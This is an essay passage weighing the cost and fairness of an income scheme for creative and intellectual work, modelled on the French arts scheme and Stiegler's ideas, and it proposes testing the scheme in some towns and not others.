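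Such an economy would be expensive. If thinking is as intermittent as Stiegler believed, most of the hours it paid for would produce nothing exceptional, and the French scheme already pays out far more than artists and their employers contribute. Somebody would also have to decide which employers deserved the label, and a local committee might prefer familiar projects, much as the people who rate language models prefer familiar text. A trial could test whether the money was well spent by introducing the income in some towns and not in others. After ten years, experienced cooks, teachers and musicians from elsewhere could judge which towns had developed something worth copying.
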